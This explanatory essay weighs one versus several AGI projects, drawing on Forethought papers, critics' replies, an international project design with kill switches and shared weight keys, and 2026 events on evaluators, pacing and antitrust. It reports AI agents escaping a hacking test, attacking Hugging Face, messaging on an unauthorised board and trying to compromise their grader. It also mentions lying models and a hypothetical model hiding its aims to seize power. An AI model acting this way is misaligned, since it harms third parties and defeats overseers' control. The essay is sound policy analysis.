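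The differences in scale are also large. Warp Speed's $13 billion for vaccines was about 23 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025, and the Manhattan Project employed over 100 times as many people as the field did that year. The smallpox eradication programme had a small central budget, but it could rely on health workers and national campaigns that already existed in many countries. An existential-risk funder can cheaply copy Warp Speed's support for several approaches through early research, but it will find it much harder to copy the expensive part, which was building factories for all the vaccines it backed before anyone knew which would work.

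## One project or several to build advanced AI

A company that builds advanced AI does safety research and may notice its rivals' mistakes, but its systems could cause a catastrophe, much as a vaccine laboratory could leak a pathogen. Separating safety research from the hazardous work is harder in AI than in vaccine development, because researchers often need a very capable model to find out whether a safety method works on one. Each additional developer therefore adds a hazard as well as a check on the others.

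Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs these effects. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. In the paper, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask what would change if the US government merged all western AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. By "western" they mostly mean American, because they don't expect any country besides the US and China to be in contention.

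Davidson and Hadshar count AI development as one project if only one body does pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Several companies that need a regulator's permission for each large training run still count as several projects. A critic replied that such strict regulation would amount to centralisation, since one body would decide who could train what. The critic seems right about the pace of development, but the companies would still have separate staff, models and profits, which affects how much power any one of them has.

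### Racing

A company that fears losing to a rival has a reason to neglect safety. It may also refuse to pause as AI passes human level, when a few months of safety work could matter most. A single western project would not face this pressure from western rivals.

Davidson and Hadshar think this gain could be modest because teams inside one project can also race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also encourage safety. Companies may look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

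Customers haven't been very demanding so far. The critic later noted that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including the critic, switched to them because they were more capable. Companies will probably fix faults that annoy people every day, but a model that hid its aims until it had a chance to seize power would seem fine to its users. Market pressure therefore probably does least to prevent this, the worst danger.

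The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead can slow down near the end and still finish first, so pooling all American computing power might reduce racing by speeding up the leader. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and pooling would bring AGI six months sooner. Its lead would grow to 15 months if China carried on as before, but would shrink to five if China responded by finishing ten months sooner.

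The plan could backfire in other ways. A government project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, or China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had created the project to beat China would also find it hard to justify a pause. But one reader pointed out that stopping a single project means persuading far fewer people than stopping several.

### Power

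Davidson and Hadshar worry most about how much power a single project would have. No other western group would have comparable systems, so few outsiders would have the expertise to expose abuses. The government could also work more closely with one project than with each of several, because its attention would not be divided. The project's leaders might secretly build the AI to favour their own interests. In the worst case, a small group could use the AI to seize permanent control of the country.

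Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems quickly and cheaply, which spreads the benefits. One reader doubted that a monopoly would keep its AI to itself when it could charge enormous prices for access. The reply was that it could sell its older models at those prices and use the best ones to extend its lead.

A single project could have safeguards, such as a law that bans it from political lobbying and lets many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But whoever controlled the project could drop these rules later, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling to survive. The owner who promises to leave a division alone can likewise break that promise later. The problem is more serious here because a project with far better AI than anyone else might be able to ignore the authorities meant to enforce the rules.

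### Stealing a model

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without its developer's permission. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money and government help for securing each one. But it might also provoke earlier and stronger attacks. If it grew large enough, it could even be harder to protect than several smaller projects, because more people could leak its secrets. A national project might have 1,000 employees, while three laboratories with 100 each would have 300 in total.

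The critic argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. In the critic's made-up example, a thief has a 50% chance of robbing a single project. With three projects, the thief's attacks are spread more thinly, so the chance of robbing each one falls to 33%, but the chance of at least one theft rises to 70%. Three projects would be as safe as one only if the thief's chance against each were below about 21%.

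The authors replied that security only has to be good enough for the threat, not as good as a single project's. They expected that the US government could protect two to five projects very well. This is plausible, but they admitted they are not security experts, and protecting five projects that well could be harder than protecting two.

Another reader thought that China's reason to steal a model should depend on what the model can do, however many companies exist, so a single project would be safer at any given level of capability. The authors answered that the decision to centralise would itself show China that the United States considered AGI decisive. They think centralising is more likely to keep models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

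### Why they lean against one project

Davidson and Hadshar's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident centralising AI development would be good. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance. They think it would greatly concentrate power but do little to prevent an AI takeover, because China would probably speed up in response and regulation could limit racing in the West without centralisation.

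They say they could be wrong if only a single project can be secure enough, if regulation fails, or if China lacks the chips to respond. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field put it. Someone who puts it at 50%, and thinks a single project would substantially reduce that risk, could accept everything else in their argument and still prefer one project.

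They expect the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement to matter more than the number of projects. A well-supervised monopoly, for example, would be very different from a badly supervised one. But the same government would have to supervise the monopoly or regulate the companies, so if it can't do one well, it may not do the other well either.

### Another draw from the urn

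The critic's main objection was that Davidson and Hadshar had left out a danger that exists even without racing. On this view, building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are safe and others are catastrophic. Each additional project draws another ball, which raises the chance that at least one is catastrophic. If each draw has a 5% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this risk doesn't depend on developers disagreeing about whether to go ahead.

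The argument assumes that one dangerous AI system is enough to cause a catastrophe. The critic thinks it probably is, because people are easy to kill, they give in to threats, and some weapons, such as engineered pathogens, are much easier to use than to defend against. If so, building a safe AGI three months before a dangerous one would do little good.

Davidson and Hadshar's side answered that one good project could also save everyone. It might discover how to align AI and share the method, prove that ordinary training produces dangerous systems, or show that careful development can be profitable. The critic thought the first had a 75% chance of making a meaningful difference if it happened, the second 30% and the third 20%, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors.

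A simple model shows how the disagreement depends on whether safe AGIs can contain dangerous ones. Suppose five projects each build an AGI, and each has the same independent chance of making it safe. There is no catastrophe if all five succeed, and there is one if all five fail. If only some succeed, there is a catastrophe unless the safe systems contain the dangerous ones. The last column gives the probability of containment needed for five projects to be as safe as one.

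| Chance that each project is safe | At least one of five is safe | All five are safe | Chance of containment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% | 24% |
| 40% | 92% | 1% | 43% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% | 76% |

So people who are pessimistic about alignment have more reason to want several attempts, unless they are also pessimistic about containment, as the critic is. Racing strengthens the case for one project. If competition lowers each project's chance from 40% to 30%, containment has to be 48% likely instead of 43% for several projects to be the better choice. If all five use alignment techniques with the same failure modes, they succeed or fail together, and extra projects make no difference in this model.

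All catastrophes are also equally bad in the model, but one reply was that a dangerous AI with no rivals would be worse than one surrounded by safe and powerful systems. Someone who took that side later became more worried about racing. They still thought two projects were probably better than one, but that two were better than six.

### Whether one project would be slower

John Wentworth objected that Davidson and Hadshar had missed the most important point, that centralising would probably slow AI progress enormously. They had mentioned bureaucracy, but only as something that might shrink the American lead. If researchers need more time to make AI safe, that slowdown could be the best argument for a single project.

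The Manhattan Project doesn't show whether centralising research slows it down, because hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before the project began. Wentworth's side preferred the example of nuclear fusion. Many small projects made quick progress in the 1960s, until supporters of one very large reactor design won most of the government money for about half a century. Others replied that fusion had needed better magnets and electronics, which arrived only later. We can't tell from this one case how much of the delay centralisation caused.

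AI companies already have plenty of private money, and their speed depends on thousands of small decisions about staff, data and failed training runs. A merged project might well make these decisions less well than the best of several competing companies, and so move more slowly. But bureaucracy slows safety research too. Davidson and Hadshar's side didn't want a delay that also made people less competent, and preferred a project that could deliberately put safety first at the critical time. A general delay is also less useful if China keeps developing AI.

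### A project that several countries control

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), the philosopher MacAskill tentatively favours a single project with shared control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the full design, which copies Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

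The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more companies to build AGI and ban other frontier training. Other countries, including China, could join. Those that stayed out but followed the rules would get a share of the profits and access to some models.

MacAskill wants a temporary monopoly so that the project can slow down when AI starts improving quickly. He also wants several countries in charge, because each would fear the others and insist on checks. This is his answer to the worry about concentrated power. The design relies partly on physical controls:

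- Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.
- The leaders of every founding country could use kill switches to disable the data centres.
- Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

These controls are harder to abandon than a promise. However, someone has to unlock the weights to use the model, and from then on they are probably easier to steal. MacAskill also doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches. In a milder version, each country could destroy only its own chips.

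The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders would hold 15% between them, and countries that follow the rules would hold 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to later investors. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

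The condition about founders may be essential. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and those votes disappeared, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. But the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the proposal, mentions only the two-thirds threshold. A real treaty would have to close this gap, or the United States might be able to decide everything alone.

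Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a further reason to share control. If AI progress becomes fast enough, the first project to build AGI could gain a large enough advantage to govern the world in effect. This makes a coalition of democracies more attractive than one government or company, and favours a temporary arrangement that the members later renegotiate. The note doesn't claim that such a coalition is best overall.

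The draft treaty allows the temporary arrangement to last up to five years after AGI, or until 2045 if that comes sooner. If power could shift as quickly as the note warns, the temporary rules would govern the years that matter most. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* records that Intelsat's members began negotiating their permanent agreements in 1969, which took effect only in 1973. Intelsat later faced many competitors and became a private company in 2001. Competition did no great harm in satellite communications but would defeat the purpose of an AGI monopoly.

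MacAskill describes the proposal as unfinished work that he doesn't plan to continue, and expects many details to be wrong. He worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power that would remain. He has also become more hesitant since writing it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

### What AI companies did in 2026

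Those incentives did not prevent a serious failure in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from OpenAI's closed environment. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. The agents also exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that graded them. One developer's mistake harmed another company, although a single national project could have made the same mistake.

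On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which urged AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. He asked for a waiver from competition law that would let rivals discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

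Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, a step that didn't require the companies to agree with each other. Sam Altman quickly endorsed the same step for OpenAI. This looks like the race to the top that Davidson and Hadshar had hoped for, at least as far as promises go.

Carrying it out has been harder. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* found in October that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with evaluators.

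Developers who rely on the same evaluators also share a weak point. Both companies work with METR, one of a handful of small groups that evaluate models. If these groups all overlook the same kind of deception, a third or fourth developer that hires them adds another hazard but little extra checking. A faulty test environment from a shared contractor could also let several companies' models escape in the same way.

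In November, METR published a separate review of Anthropic, which had given it internal data and let it interview staff. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. The review covered mid-August to late October and compared the pace with the previous year's, so it can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after Amodei's essay, only that the company had been speeding up before it.

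Anthropic removed many details before publication. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are believable and arise because Anthropic has competitors. A single project could share such details among its own staff, though it might tell outsiders even less.

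### A limit that rivals could share

Companies that want to slow down together need to agree on what to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed log-perplexity as a measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next small piece of a text, so a lower score is better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next piece rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model.

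Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit based on this and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI.

He admits that companies train and test on different data, which makes their perplexity scores hard to compare. Teaching a model to reason at length also makes it much more capable without improving its score, so a company could respect a limit on perplexity and still pull ahead through later training. Even so, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to achieve more with the same computing power.

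The proposal to use perplexity as an AI safety metric comes from OpenAI alone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that neither Pachocki's post nor a TechCrunch report about it mentions any other developer accepting the idea. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no comparable figures from other companies were available.

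### Whether competitors can coordinate without merging

A joint limit on AI development could break competition law in the United States, because an agreement between rivals to develop AI more slowly can look like an agreement to restrict output. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (AP, 2026) reports that a lawsuit in September accused the four companies of making such an agreement. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Law360) reports that AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning a way to keep out new competitors.

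Sharing safety information carries much less legal risk for AI companies than agreeing to pause development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 government policy under which exchanging technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to break competition law. Officials have also offered to meet AI companies that have specific concerns. But the 2014 policy doesn't clearly cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates. So rival companies can probably warn each other about a dangerous flaw today, but they may need a new law or a government order to pause together.

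A regulator could set the limit itself, without a private agreement. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a central body could approve each training run that would produce a significantly more capable model. They also suggest centralising only pre-training and safety testing, and leaving private companies to adapt and sell the models. This would end racing in the most dangerous stage and spread some of the power, but the central project would still control the models everyone else depended on.

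Any limit also needs penalties. Suppose a company could gain $10 billion by secretly exceeding the limit, but would lose that gain and pay a $30 billion penalty if an evaluator caught it. Cheating would lose money on average if the chance of getting caught were above 25%. Without a penalty, the company has nothing to lose by trying, however good the evaluators are. The voluntary accord that President Trump presented in September only encourages companies to use outside auditors.

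An American agreement also would not bind developers in China. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 23%. If four of them slow down and use the time to cut their own risk to 2% each, the total falls to 12%. But if the fifth takes the chance to rush ahead and triples its own risk to 15%, the total is 22%, almost as high as without the agreement.
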